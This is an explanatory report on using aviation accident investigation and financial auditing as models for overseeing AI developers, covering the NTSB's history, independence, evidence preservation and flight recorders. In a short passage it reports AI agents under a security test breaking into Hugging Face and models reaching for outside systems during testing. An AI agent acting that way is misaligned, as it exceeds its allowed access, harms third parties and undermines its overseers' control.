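# Independent accident investigation and auditing as models for overseeing AI developers

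## Accident investigation, auditing and the oversight of AI developers

Accident investigation and financial auditing are two established ways of examining a company from outside. An accident board is a public body that investigates accidents to find their causes and recommend changes. It does not regulate or punish. A financial auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives a signed opinion on them. Both exist because passengers, investors and governments cannot see what happens inside an airline or a bank, and have had reason not to rely entirely on what the company tells them.

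AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no accident investigation board and only the beginnings of an auditing profession. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Researchers, legislators and some developers have proposed borrowing accident investigation from aviation and auditing from accounting. It is uncertain how much of either approach would work for AI. AI auditors lack settled rules like those of accounting, which took generations to develop. Accident investigators would also have to examine models whose developers, unlike aircraft designers, do not know what each part is for.

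### Regulating, testing, investigating and auditing

The word "oversight" covers at least four activities, and a body that does one of them well may be badly placed to do another.

Regulating means setting rules and enforcing them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation. It issues certificates to pilots and can impose civil penalties. AI is regulated much less. Some US states have passed laws on the most capable models, but Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

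Testing examines a product, which for AI mostly means giving a model a set of tasks and scoring the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes automated testing as a repeatable method in which no person judges the individual answers and another language model often does the scoring. The result is a score or a list of faults, useful mainly to the developer and its customers. Government bodies also test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from more than two dozen organisations, reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then fixed them.

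An accident investigator starts with something that has gone wrong and works backwards to find out why. In the United States, the accident board for transport is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress has charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, along with significant events on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial space flight. The board determines the probable cause, its formal finding of why the accident happened, and issues safety recommendations to the regulators, manufacturers or operators who could prevent the next one. In October 2026, for instance, it issued six recommendations on uncrewed vessels after a case in which one belonging to the US ocean agency NOAA was hard to detect and poorly monitored.

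Audits take place on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In a financial audit, a company's managers claim that its accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The auditor checks that claim against the evidence and the accounting rules, then signs an opinion for shareholders and lenders, who will never see the books. Brundage and colleagues define an audit more broadly, as a process in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true (such as how much computing power a training run used), from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

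On this definition, testing a model differs from auditing its developer, though people often call both an audit. A model can pass every test while the company that made it guards it badly, ignores its own safety procedures or runs a more dangerous version in-house. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Similarly, a passenger can learn little about how an airline maintains an aircraft from the flight tests that its type has passed.

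Auditors also need standards to audit against. Accountants have detailed ones, but Brundage and colleagues describe those for outside assessment of AI companies as "nascent". AI systems also change so quickly that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapses when its assumptions no longer hold. They also propose new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, where auditing begins to overlap with accident investigation.

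### Five questions about independence

Asking five separate questions about an examiner's independence is more useful than classing the examiner as independent or not, because the same examiner can do well on one question and badly on another.

- Who appoints the examiner? A company that picks its own can pick a lenient one, and can replace one that turns out to be strict. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop developers from shopping around.
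- Who pays? An examiner who depends on the company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy. Much of the outside assessment of AI has lived on philanthropy instead, which a proposal published by Tech Policy Press calls unpredictable and insufficient. Its remedy is a common fund into which the leading developers would pay.
- Who sets the scope? If the company chooses the questions, an examiner can answer all of them honestly and still miss the one that mattered.
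- What access is guaranteed? The important word is "guaranteed". Developers do open private information to outsiders, but usually through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A company can decline to sign the next one.
- Who controls publication? Where the company can edit or withhold the findings, a reader has no way to tell a clean result from a suppressed bad one.

A company pays its financial auditor, which seems to threaten the auditor's independence, but it may not rewrite the auditor's opinion. The arrangement was reversed for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, took no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published text.

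Independence and access are also hard to combine. Someone who studies an AI product using only public information is independent of the developer but may learn very little. The developer's own staff can see everything, but outsiders have good reason to discount what they say. For now, outside assessors usually try to get both by negotiating access with the developer, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. The law gives accident boards and financial auditors much of their access, which is a large part of why they are of interest as models for AI oversight.

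### Models, agents and the records they leave

An AI model is a program that takes an input, such as a question or a block of computer code, and produces an output. Its developer trains it by repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so theft of the weights is serious. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints can help show when a behaviour first appeared.

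An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through many steps of a task without a person approving each one. A developer can run thousands of agents at once from a single model. A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run. It contains the inputs the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions and the results. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before it acts or answers.

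An agent's chain of thought is valuable to an investigator because it can suggest why the agent did something, while a log of actions shows only what it did. The chain of thought may become harder to use, however. Brundage and colleagues expect future systems to combine several interacting models whose solutions are difficult to follow even for someone who can read the reasoning.

Internal deployment means that a developer puts a model to real use inside the company, whether or not it ever sells access to the public. Oversight that covers only released products would miss this use. A developer might keep its most dangerous systems in-house, and a model that no customer has used can still do harm, for example by reaching computers outside the company. Developers have begun to set their own checks at this stage. According to Lehane, OpenAI required its model Astra to pass an alignment evaluation,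 a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend, before wider internal use.

### Why the comparison came to the fore in 2026

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a TED talk in April 2024 that there should be a mechanism for reporting AI failures, as there is for plane crashes, according to PYMNTS. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues observed that independent scrutiny of cars, aircraft and food often began only after major disasters, and argued that it would be better not to wait for one with AI.

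Incidents followed within months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (2026) describes several incidents in which models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached, or tried to reach, outside systems during testing. These failures occurred during development, where the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

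Outsiders saw that evidence largely because the developer let them. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, wrote that as far as they knew, the only people to have examined the Hugging Face break-in "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They acknowledged that law enforcement had received a report and that several attorneys general had shown interest. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation. Prosecutors and senators can compel evidence without the developer's consent. Arnold and Llerena complained specifically that no government agency had both the mandate and the technical expertise to establish what had happened.

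Scrutiny before release also depended on the developer's consent. Axios's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) describes the US government's review of Astra as voluntary, although it was the first model OpenAI had placed at its own "critical" level of cyber capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that its member firms use outside assessors "where appropriate", which leaves the firms considerable discretion.

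Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the aviation comparison on September 15, 2026, at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. He called the Hugging Face breach the worst accident OpenAI had seen, according to Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*. He also said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology", and The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he pointed to the FAA and the NTSB as models worth copying. Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026) names the same two agencies. Both outlets paraphrase this remark, so his exact wording is uncertain, but his general meaning is clear from a Chinese account of the same conversation by 赵, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*. In that account, Altman credits the safety of flying to a culture of reporting accidents,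 accumulated experience and federal agencies, and calls on AI companies to build a similar culture of transparent reporting.

Of his two examples, the FAA regulates aviation and the NTSB investigates accidents. Reporting is separate from both, since an airline that reports an accident triggers an investigation but does not run it. AI companies could quickly adopt a culture of reporting on their own, but a board with the right to demand their records would require an act of Congress.

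Altman said that day that AI companies were capable of regulating themselves, and promised, "We will get it right" (Martin, 2026, *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) quotes him as "very confident" that the industry could develop the technology safely. OpenAI had taken a firmer position in writing six days earlier, when Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents, though Lehane did not ask for an accident board.

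Others in the industry wanted less oversight. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the same conference that no new laws were necessary and that a company should pause if it loses confidence in a product. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta later argued that developers already have every incentive to prevent harm because they face heavy liability if their models cause it. The liability argument has some merit, but airlines and aircraft makers face lawsuits too, and the United States still keeps an accident board, in part because a court can weigh only the evidence that somebody has preserved and understood. Critics from opposite ends of American politics rejected self-regulation altogether. Martin quotes both Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, against leaving such decisions to the companies' owners.

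Within three weeks of Altman's talk, the industry's leaders signed on to a voluntary safety pact put forward by President Trump (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*).

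## How accident boards were separated from airlines and regulators

The United States tried four other arrangements before 1974, when Congress gave the NTSB the form that Altman cites as a model. Each attached the investigators to an agency whose conduct they might have to criticise, and the problem usually became clear only after a crash or a dispute.

### A department that investigated its own airways

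In the Air Commerce Act of 1926, Congress made the Department of Commerce responsible for investigating the causes of aircraft accidents and for most of the rest of civil aviation. The department licensed pilots, certified aircraft, and built and ran the airways, the chains of light beacons and radio transmitters that pilots followed at night and in cloud. It also had a duty to encourage the new industry. Combining these roles was reasonable at the time, since few people outside the department and the airlines knew much about aircraft. But when a pilot got lost in bad weather, a faulty radio beacon was an obvious possible cause, and the department was then investigating its own equipment.

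On May 6, 1935, a TWA airliner low on fuel and unable to land at Kansas City in fog crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Air Commerce faulted the airline and the weather forecasters, while TWA blamed the government's navigation aids. The Senate then opened its own inquiry under Royal Copeland of New York, whose committee strongly criticized the Bureau's navigation aids and its operation of them in a 1936 report. The senators were hardly disinterested, since Cutting had been their colleague, and their report is not obviously a better account of the crash than the Bureau's. Nobody could settle the matter, because the country's only expert investigators worked for the Bureau, whose own conduct was in question.

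The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 took aviation away from the Commerce Department and divided the work. A five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority regulated the airlines and wrote the safety rules, while an administrator ran the airways. A separate Air Safety Board of three members, one of whom had to be a working airline pilot, investigated accidents and recommended changes. This arrangement was close to the modern design but lasted less than two years. The board's members quarrelled, and President Roosevelt abolished it in a 1940 reorganisation, over the protests of the pilots' union. Two months later an airliner crashed at Lovettsville, Virginia, killing all 25 people on board, including another senator, Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota. The timing made the abolition look bad, though nothing suggests that the board would have prevented the crash.

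Accident investigation now passed to a bureau of the new Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). The CAB did not run the airways, so it was free of the conflict that had compromised the Commerce Department. However, it regulated airlines' routes and fares, and it also wrote the safety rules, so an investigator who found a rule inadequate was criticising his own employer. In 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, Congress moved the rule-writing to the new Federal Aviation Agency, today's FAA. The CAB continued to investigate accidents and regulate routes and fares.

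The NTSB began work in 1967, when Congress gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation. According to the NTSB's history, Congress thought that a single organisation with a clear mission could do more for safety than separate agencies for each kind of transport. The board was formally independent in its findings, but it was part of the department and relied on it for money and administrative support. The FAA belonged to the same department, so a finding against the FAA would embarrass the department that funded the investigators.

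Congress removed the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. Its stated reason was that no federal agency could properly investigate accidents unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. Congress wanted the board to be independent of the regulator as much as of the airlines, because an accident may reveal a fault in the government's own supervision.

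In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The NTSB found that four critical bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory staff. It also named the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning as a contributing cause, since the FAA had not made Boeing fix a recurring problem with its records of removed parts. Investigators employed by the FAA would probably have found it much harder to criticize the agency in this way.

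### The design of the 1974 board

The President nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. By law, no more than three may belong to one party (Fortune, 2025), and at least three must have technical or professional expertise in fields such as safety engineering or accident reconstruction. The chairman needs a second Senate confirmation for that post. Members may stay after their terms expire until successors arrive, so the board does not empty when terms expire. The statute let the President remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

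Congress also protected the NTSB's budget request. The board must send Congress a copy when it sends the request to the President's budget office, and no other official may insist on approving it first. This is meant to show Congress what the board thinks it needs, as well as what the President is willing to ask for.

NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) confirms that the board has no regulatory or enforcement powers. This is a weakness when a regulator ignores the board's recommendations, but it also means that the board has no rules of its own to defend, unlike the CAB before 1958. The board also cannot impose fines, which should make witnesses a little less guarded, although they may still face the FAA, a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer later.

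The NTSB is not completely separate from the FAA. The law requires the board to let the Transportation Department take part in its aviation investigations, but bars the department from helping to decide the probable cause. For many accidents involving small private aircraft, FAA inspectors still gather the facts at the site on the board's behalf. The NTSB also acts as a kind of court for pilots and mariners appealing penalties from the FAA or the Coast Guard, and received 284 such cases in 2025. This role has little to do with accident investigation, but it became important when a board member challenged his dismissal.

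### Independence under international, British and European rules

The international rules for accident investigation are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, maintains the annex. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex also requires each state to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere with an investigation.

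Normally the state where the accident happens leads the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send accredited representatives, which lets outsiders see the evidence and makes a cover-up harder. The NTSB does this for the United States and expects to support more than 450 new foreign investigations a year. But Annex 13 leaves enforcement largely to the states themselves, which may notify ICAO that their practice differs. When Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iran led the investigation because the wreckage lay on its territory. Its report blamed an error by an air defence operator. Ukraine and Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, rejected the report as inadequate, but foreign representatives cannot take over an investigation,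 even from a government with a stake in its findings.

Congress separated American accident investigators from the transport department in 1974, but Britain has never done the same. Its Air Accidents Investigation Branch dates back to 1915, when the army appointed an inspector of accidents for the Royal Flying Corps. The branch is independent of the body it most often needs to criticise, the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates aviation as a separate public corporation. But it is still part of the Department for Transport, which sets aviation policy and provides its budget. The branch nevertheless has an excellent reputation. This is some evidence that investigators don't need a total break from government where ministers habitually leave the chief inspector alone, though a new body could not rely on such a habit.

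European Union Regulation 996/2010 requires every member state to have a permanent safety investigation authority, functionally independent of the bodies that certify aircraft, license crews, control air traffic or run airports, and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its task. Functional independence allows the authority to share a ministry with those bodies, provided that nobody instructs it on how to run an investigation. Member states must also give it the means to do its work. The regulation is more specific than Annex 13 about whom investigators must be independent of, and it is binding under EU law.

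### Erebus

The New Zealand government lost a great deal of trust by investigating itself after a plane crash in 1979. On November 28 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing trip to Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The government owned the airline. The Ministry of Transport's Civil Aviation Division had approved the Antarctic flights, and the chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, worked in the same ministry.

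Chippindale's 1980 report gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level toward an area where the ground and horizon were hard to make out, when the crew were unsure of their position. This conclusion suited the airline and the ministry best, though that does not make it wrong.

The government also appointed a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, under a judge, Peter Mahon. His 1981 report reached a different conclusion, that the dominant cause was a change to the coordinates in the aircraft's navigation computer. Airline staff had made the change hours before departure and had not told the crew. The pilots believed they were flying down the flat expanse of McMurdo Sound, but the computer was steering them toward the mountain, and in the white light they could not see the slope ahead. Mahon also accused airline witnesses of "an orchestrated litany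 of lies".

New Zealand's Court of Appeal, and then the Privy Council, ruled against Mahon over that accusation because he had not given the people he accused a fair chance to answer it. The courts did not overturn his account of the cause. Some aviation specialists still prefer Chippindale's account, arguing that a captain should not descend without being sure of his position, whatever has been programmed into the computer.

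There is no good evidence that anyone in the ministry told Chippindale what to find. But given his position, he could not dispel the suspicion, and many New Zealanders, particularly the pilots' families, never accepted his report. Mahon had no tie to the ministry and still went further than his evidence and procedure allowed, so independence did not guarantee a fair inquiry. In 1990 New Zealand set up a separate Transport Accident Investigation Commission, with Chippindale as its first chief investigator.

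### Removals from the NTSB since 2025

A President who can dismiss a board's members keeps some power over the board even after it has left a department. On May 5, 2025, Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the NTSB's vice chairman, received an email from the White House personnel office ending his membership immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. His term ran to the end of 2026. The Associated Press (2025) called the removal rare and reported that the board had nearly 1,250 active cases at the time, including the midair collision over Washington that had killed 67 people in January.

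Brown sued, and while the case was pending, the Senate voted 50 to 45 on February 25, 2026, to confirm John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive, to his seat (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, voted against DeLeeuw. She objected less to his qualifications than to the "dangerous precedent" of replacing a member who was still contesting his removal in court (quoted in AIN, 2026).

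Nine days after that vote, the White House fired Todd Inman, a Republican whose term ran to the end of 2027. It said it had received reports that he drank on the job and harassed staff, which Inman denied (Funk 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). The alleged conduct, if true, might well have met the legal test for removal. But Inman said he received no explanation when he was fired, and without a hearing, outsiders could not tell whether the reports were true.

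On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of expert commissions from dismissal without cause, on the theory that their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power. On the same day, it let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of that institution's distinct history. In dissent,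 Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

The Court did not rule on the NTSB, and because the NTSB does not regulate, Brown had an argument that the trade commissioner lacked. The *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025), filed by Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents him, argued that NTSB members "do not exercise substantial or considerable executive power". Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected this argument on October 31, 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Friedrich held that after *Slaughter* NTSB members do exercise executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from removal. The judge also dismissed Brown's discrimination claim, though he can bring it again, and dismissed a companion suit over DeLeeuw's appointment.

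The board's role in hearing appeals probably hurt Brown's case, since *Slaughter* treats in-house adjudication as executive. A future accident board for AI that heard no appeals would have a slightly better case for protecting its members from removal, but it would probably still lose. The Supreme Court said an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a board that can force a company to surrender its records seems to do that.

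Some protection remains. The Senate must still confirm new members, and the limit of three per party still stands, although a President need not fill the other two seats. The board also needs a quorum of three to act. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums as one way for Congress to keep some influence after *Slaughter*, since the Senate can withhold confirmations, but the agency may then be unable to act quickly or at all.

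At the NTSB, the quorum requirement seems to have affected the timing of departures without preventing them. Eno Transportation Weekly's *NTSB’s Graham Resigning from Board* (2026) suggests that the White House had wanted to dismiss Inman for some time, but waited for DeLeeuw's confirmation so that the board could still act. This is an inference, but the dates fit. The Senate confirmed another member, Thomas Chapman, to a new term on August 7, 2026. Three weeks later the vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on October 2, little more than four months into a term that ran to 2030. Eno found the timing odd and noted that the White House had apparently not planned for his departure, since it had just given DeLeeuw a seat with less than a year left instead of Graham's longer one.

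Graham's departure would leave three members unless the Senate seated another before October 2 (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). The three are Chapman, DeLeeuw and Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board. Homendy and Chapman are Democrats, so the removals have not given the President's party control. But with three members, one more dismissal or resignation would leave the board without a quorum. Staff can complete most routine cases under delegated authority, and issued 1,418 of the 1,436 reports in 2025. The members adopted the other 18, which include the major disasters.

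The board's published work so far shows no sign that it has become less critical of the government. It criticized the FAA over the Boeing panel seven weeks after Brown's removal. This is only partly reassuring, because outsiders could not tell if a member had quietly dropped a difficult question.

### The five questions applied to the NTSB

Airlines and manufacturers have no say in who sits on the board, but some members used to work for them. DeLeeuw came from American Airlines, and NTSB (2026) describes Graham as a former top safety official at Textron Aviation, which makes aircraft. A board of people who had never worked in the industry would be more independent of it but much less competent. The usual remedy is for members to recuse themselves from cases involving a former employer. The White House is now the greater threat to independence in appointments, because it can dismiss a member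 whose questions it dislikes.

The NTSB has much more power to obtain evidence and publish findings than anyone who has examined an AI developer. It can issue subpoenas, and its members vote on the findings in major cases, so a company that objects to a report cannot change it.

Taxpayers fund the NTSB through the President's request and Congress's appropriation, and airlines pay it no fees. The 2027 request went to Congress as the law provides, but the accompanying letter says that it "reflects the President's request", so Congress may have learned less about the board's own view than it was meant to under the 1974 design. The request is for $145 million for operations, the same as the year before and $6 million below what Congress had authorised, plus $42 million to move the headquarters. The NTSB warned that without the moving money it would have to cut safety staff significantly. Retirements,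 other departures and a federal hiring freeze had already reduced its workforce from 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 416 in September 2025.

Funding in turn affects which accidents the board investigates. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident, so no airline can ask it to skip one. Its coverage of other kinds of transport is less complete. Its annual report for 2025 lists, in an appendix of about twenty pages, investigations that it did not complete, including pipeline and railway accidents that it had a legal duty to investigate.

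## How evidence is preserved after an aircraft accident

Even a well-funded accident board needs hours to get investigators to the scene. Until they arrive, the airline, which may have caused the accident, holds most of the evidence. Federal rules therefore require the airline to preserve evidence from the moment of the accident, and aircraft carry recorders that are already running when it happens.

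### Which events an airline must report

Under US regulations, an aircraft's operator must notify the nearest NTSB office of an accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" (eCFR, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*). An event counts as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, at any time between the first person boarding for the flight and the last one leaving. Serious injuries include a broken arm, but not a broken toe, and any injury that leads to a hospital stay of more than 48 hours starting within a week of the injury. Dented skin or the failure of a single engine is not substantial damage. These definitions leave the operator little room to decide for itself that an accident was too minor to report.

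Operators must also report certain serious incidents even if nobody is hurt. These include in-flight fires, flight control failures, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and airliners landing on a taxiway. They also include runway incursions, in which an aircraft strays onto a runway that another is using, if a crew has to act immediately to avoid a collision.

NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) added six types of incident to the list that must be reported to the board, including engine failures that throw debris out anywhere but the exhaust. Airlines already had to report engine failures to the FAA, but according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2010), the NTSB had been losing critical evidence because it heard about them late. The firm says that a report to the FAA does not satisfy the duty to notify the board.

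The first notice identifies the aircraft, operator and pilot, and gives the time, the place, the number of people killed or seriously injured, the known damage and any dangerous cargo. The operator does not have to explain what went wrong. Within ten days of an accident, the operator files a written report, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to write one. For a serious incident, it files a report only if the board asks.

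### Who may touch the wreckage

An operator must preserve evidence after every event it is required to report, whether or not the NTSB asks it to. The evidence includes the wreckage, cargo and mail, along with all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance and of its crew, including the contents of the flight recorders. The operator must also keep every internal document and memo about the accident, including managers' emails, until the board says otherwise.

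Before the NTSB takes custody, people may move wreckage only as far as necessary to free someone injured or trapped, to protect the wreckage from further damage or to protect the public. If possible, they must first sketch, describe and photograph the wreckage's original position and any significant impact marks, since the distance between two pieces can show which came off first. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority has a similar rule and also requires anyone who removes wreckage to keep it in separate areas that show which part of the aircraft it came from.

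Once the board has custody, its investigator in charge decides who may examine what. When the investigators have finished, they release the wreckage to its owner in writing and list any parts they are keeping.

New Zealand's rule expressly allows people to disconnect the flight recorders. The American rule requires operators to preserve the recordings but does not mention switching the recorders off. This matters because a voice recorder left running can record over the evidence.

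### Flight recorders

An airliner must carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores at least 25 hours of measurements, such as altitude, airspeed, heading, engine power and the positions of the controls. Recent airliners must record at least 88 types of measurement. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, conversation and any other sounds that a microphone above the pilots picks up. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can use engine noise to work out how fast an engine was turning, and can time a stall warning or the movement of the landing gear. They can also hear what the pilots thought was happening. If the flight data shows that a pilot pushed the nose down, for example, the audio is more likely to explain why.

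Many airlines also voluntarily install a third device, the quick access recorder, to monitor their own flying. Its data is easy to download, but no rule requires it to survive a crash. The mandatory recorders keep their memory in an armoured case, usually near the tail, where impact damage tends to be less severe. Under current standards, the case must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. An airline buying recorders only for its own purposes would have little reason to pay for that protection.

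The crew has little control over what the recorders capture or keep. The voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and stops when it powers down. Pilots can, however, stop a recorder by pulling its circuit breaker. Many voice recorders also have an erase button, but it works only on the ground with the parking brake set.

After an accident, the recorders go to the NTSB's laboratory. Technicians download the data normally unless a unit is damaged, in which case they remove the memory and read it with other equipment. They convert the stored values into speeds, heights and angles, then line up the data with the audio using events recorded on both, such as radio transmissions. A group of specialists listens to the audio and writes a transcript.

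Investigators can use recorder data to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the recorder was installed. After a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in the Portland accident of January 2024, they had to explain how it had stayed on without its bolts through more than 150 earlier flights. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how Boeing engineers used vertical accelerations from the quick access recorder, which held data from the last nine flights, to estimate the load on the plug. The plug weighed 63 pounds, but its effective weight fell to about 25 pounds at one point in those flights. The NTSB concluded that the plug had moved upward by fractions of an inch over several flights until it cleared its fittings.

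### The overwritten recordings

Until recently, American rules required a cockpit voice recorder to keep only the last two hours of sound. When the memory is full, the recorder replaces the oldest sound with the newest. In a major crash the aircraft loses electrical power, which stops the recorder and preserves the two hours before the crash. But if the aircraft lands safely and the power stays on, the recorder keeps running and replaces the sound of the emergency with that of an empty cockpit. The two-hour limit therefore preserved evidence from major crashes better than evidence from near misses, from which investigators could have learned a lot without anyone dying.

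On the evening of January 13, 2023, an American Airlines Boeing 777 bound for London took a wrong turn at New York's JFK airport and crossed a runway where a Delta Boeing 737 had just begun its takeoff. A warning system alerted the controller, who cancelled Delta's takeoff clearance. The 737 had reached about 105 knots and was about 2,300 feet from the crossing point. Nobody was hurt, and neither aircraft was damaged.

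The American crew then flew on to London, a flight several times longer than the recorder's loop. The Delta crew returned to the gate, but investigators got no usable audio from that cockpit either. According to AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Outlines Runway Incursion Near Miss* (2023), American did not answer a question about its policy on preserving recordings, so it was unclear whether the crew or someone else at the company decided to let the recorder run.

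NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024) concluded that the American Airlines pilots had gone the wrong way because other tasks distracted them. Position data showed where both aircraft had been, but the board had only the pilots' memories of what happened in the cockpit. Nobody documented these until a month later, after the American Airlines pilots had refused to let investigators record their interviews. The board's finding is plausible, but the best evidence on this point, the cockpit audio, was missing. It would probably have shown what the pilots were attending to from minute to minute, and whether they were chatting about something else.

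A year later, the Alaska Airlines crew landed back in Portland within about twenty minutes of losing the door plug. The plug had blown off at around 5:11 pm, so someone had to stop the voice recorder by about 7:11 to save the sound. The airline's manual instructed crews to pull the circuit breakers for both recorders as soon as possible after securing the aircraft. The pilots did not, and by the time mechanics reached the cockpit it was too late. The earliest sound recovered was from 6:31 pm, more than an hour after the landing. The data recorder, which had a far bigger memory, still held the whole flight.

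Despite the missing audio, the NTSB found out why the plug came off. But without the audio it could not determine why the captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone. Because the board did not know whether noise, equipment or training was to blame, it could not recommend a remedy.

The NTSB lists 22 investigations between June 2019 and February 2025 that were hampered by overwritten audio. Ten involved runway incursions, and in three of those the board also received late notice.

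### From two hours to 25

The NTSB first tried to change what crews did. In 2002 it asked the FAA to make operators switch off the voice recorder immediately after any flight with a reportable event. The FAA issued a notice advising them to do so, and the board accepted this for airlines, but recordings were still being lost. After the Alaska accident the board again asked for a requirement, this time covering ground staff as well as pilots. The FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), issued in response on July 1, recommends that company manuals include an instruction to pull the recorder's circuit breaker, but compliance is voluntary.

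The other solution was to lengthen the cockpit voice recorder's loop. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over a waiting aircraft before climbing away. The recorder had recorded over the approach before the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was. In October 2018 the NTSB recommended that new aircraft carry 25-hour recorders and, separately, that operators retrofit existing aircraft. European rules have required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built since January 2021.

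The FAA proposed a rule for new aircraft in December 2023, more than five years after the recommendation. In May 2024, Congress set its own deadlines, which also covered existing airliners. The FAA completed its rule in February 2026, almost nine months after the statutory requirement for new airliners took effect. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* gives the present deadlines:

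| Aircraft | 25-hour voice recorder required |
| --- | --- |
| Airliners built on or after May 16, 2025 | Now |
| Older airliners | By May 16, 2030 |
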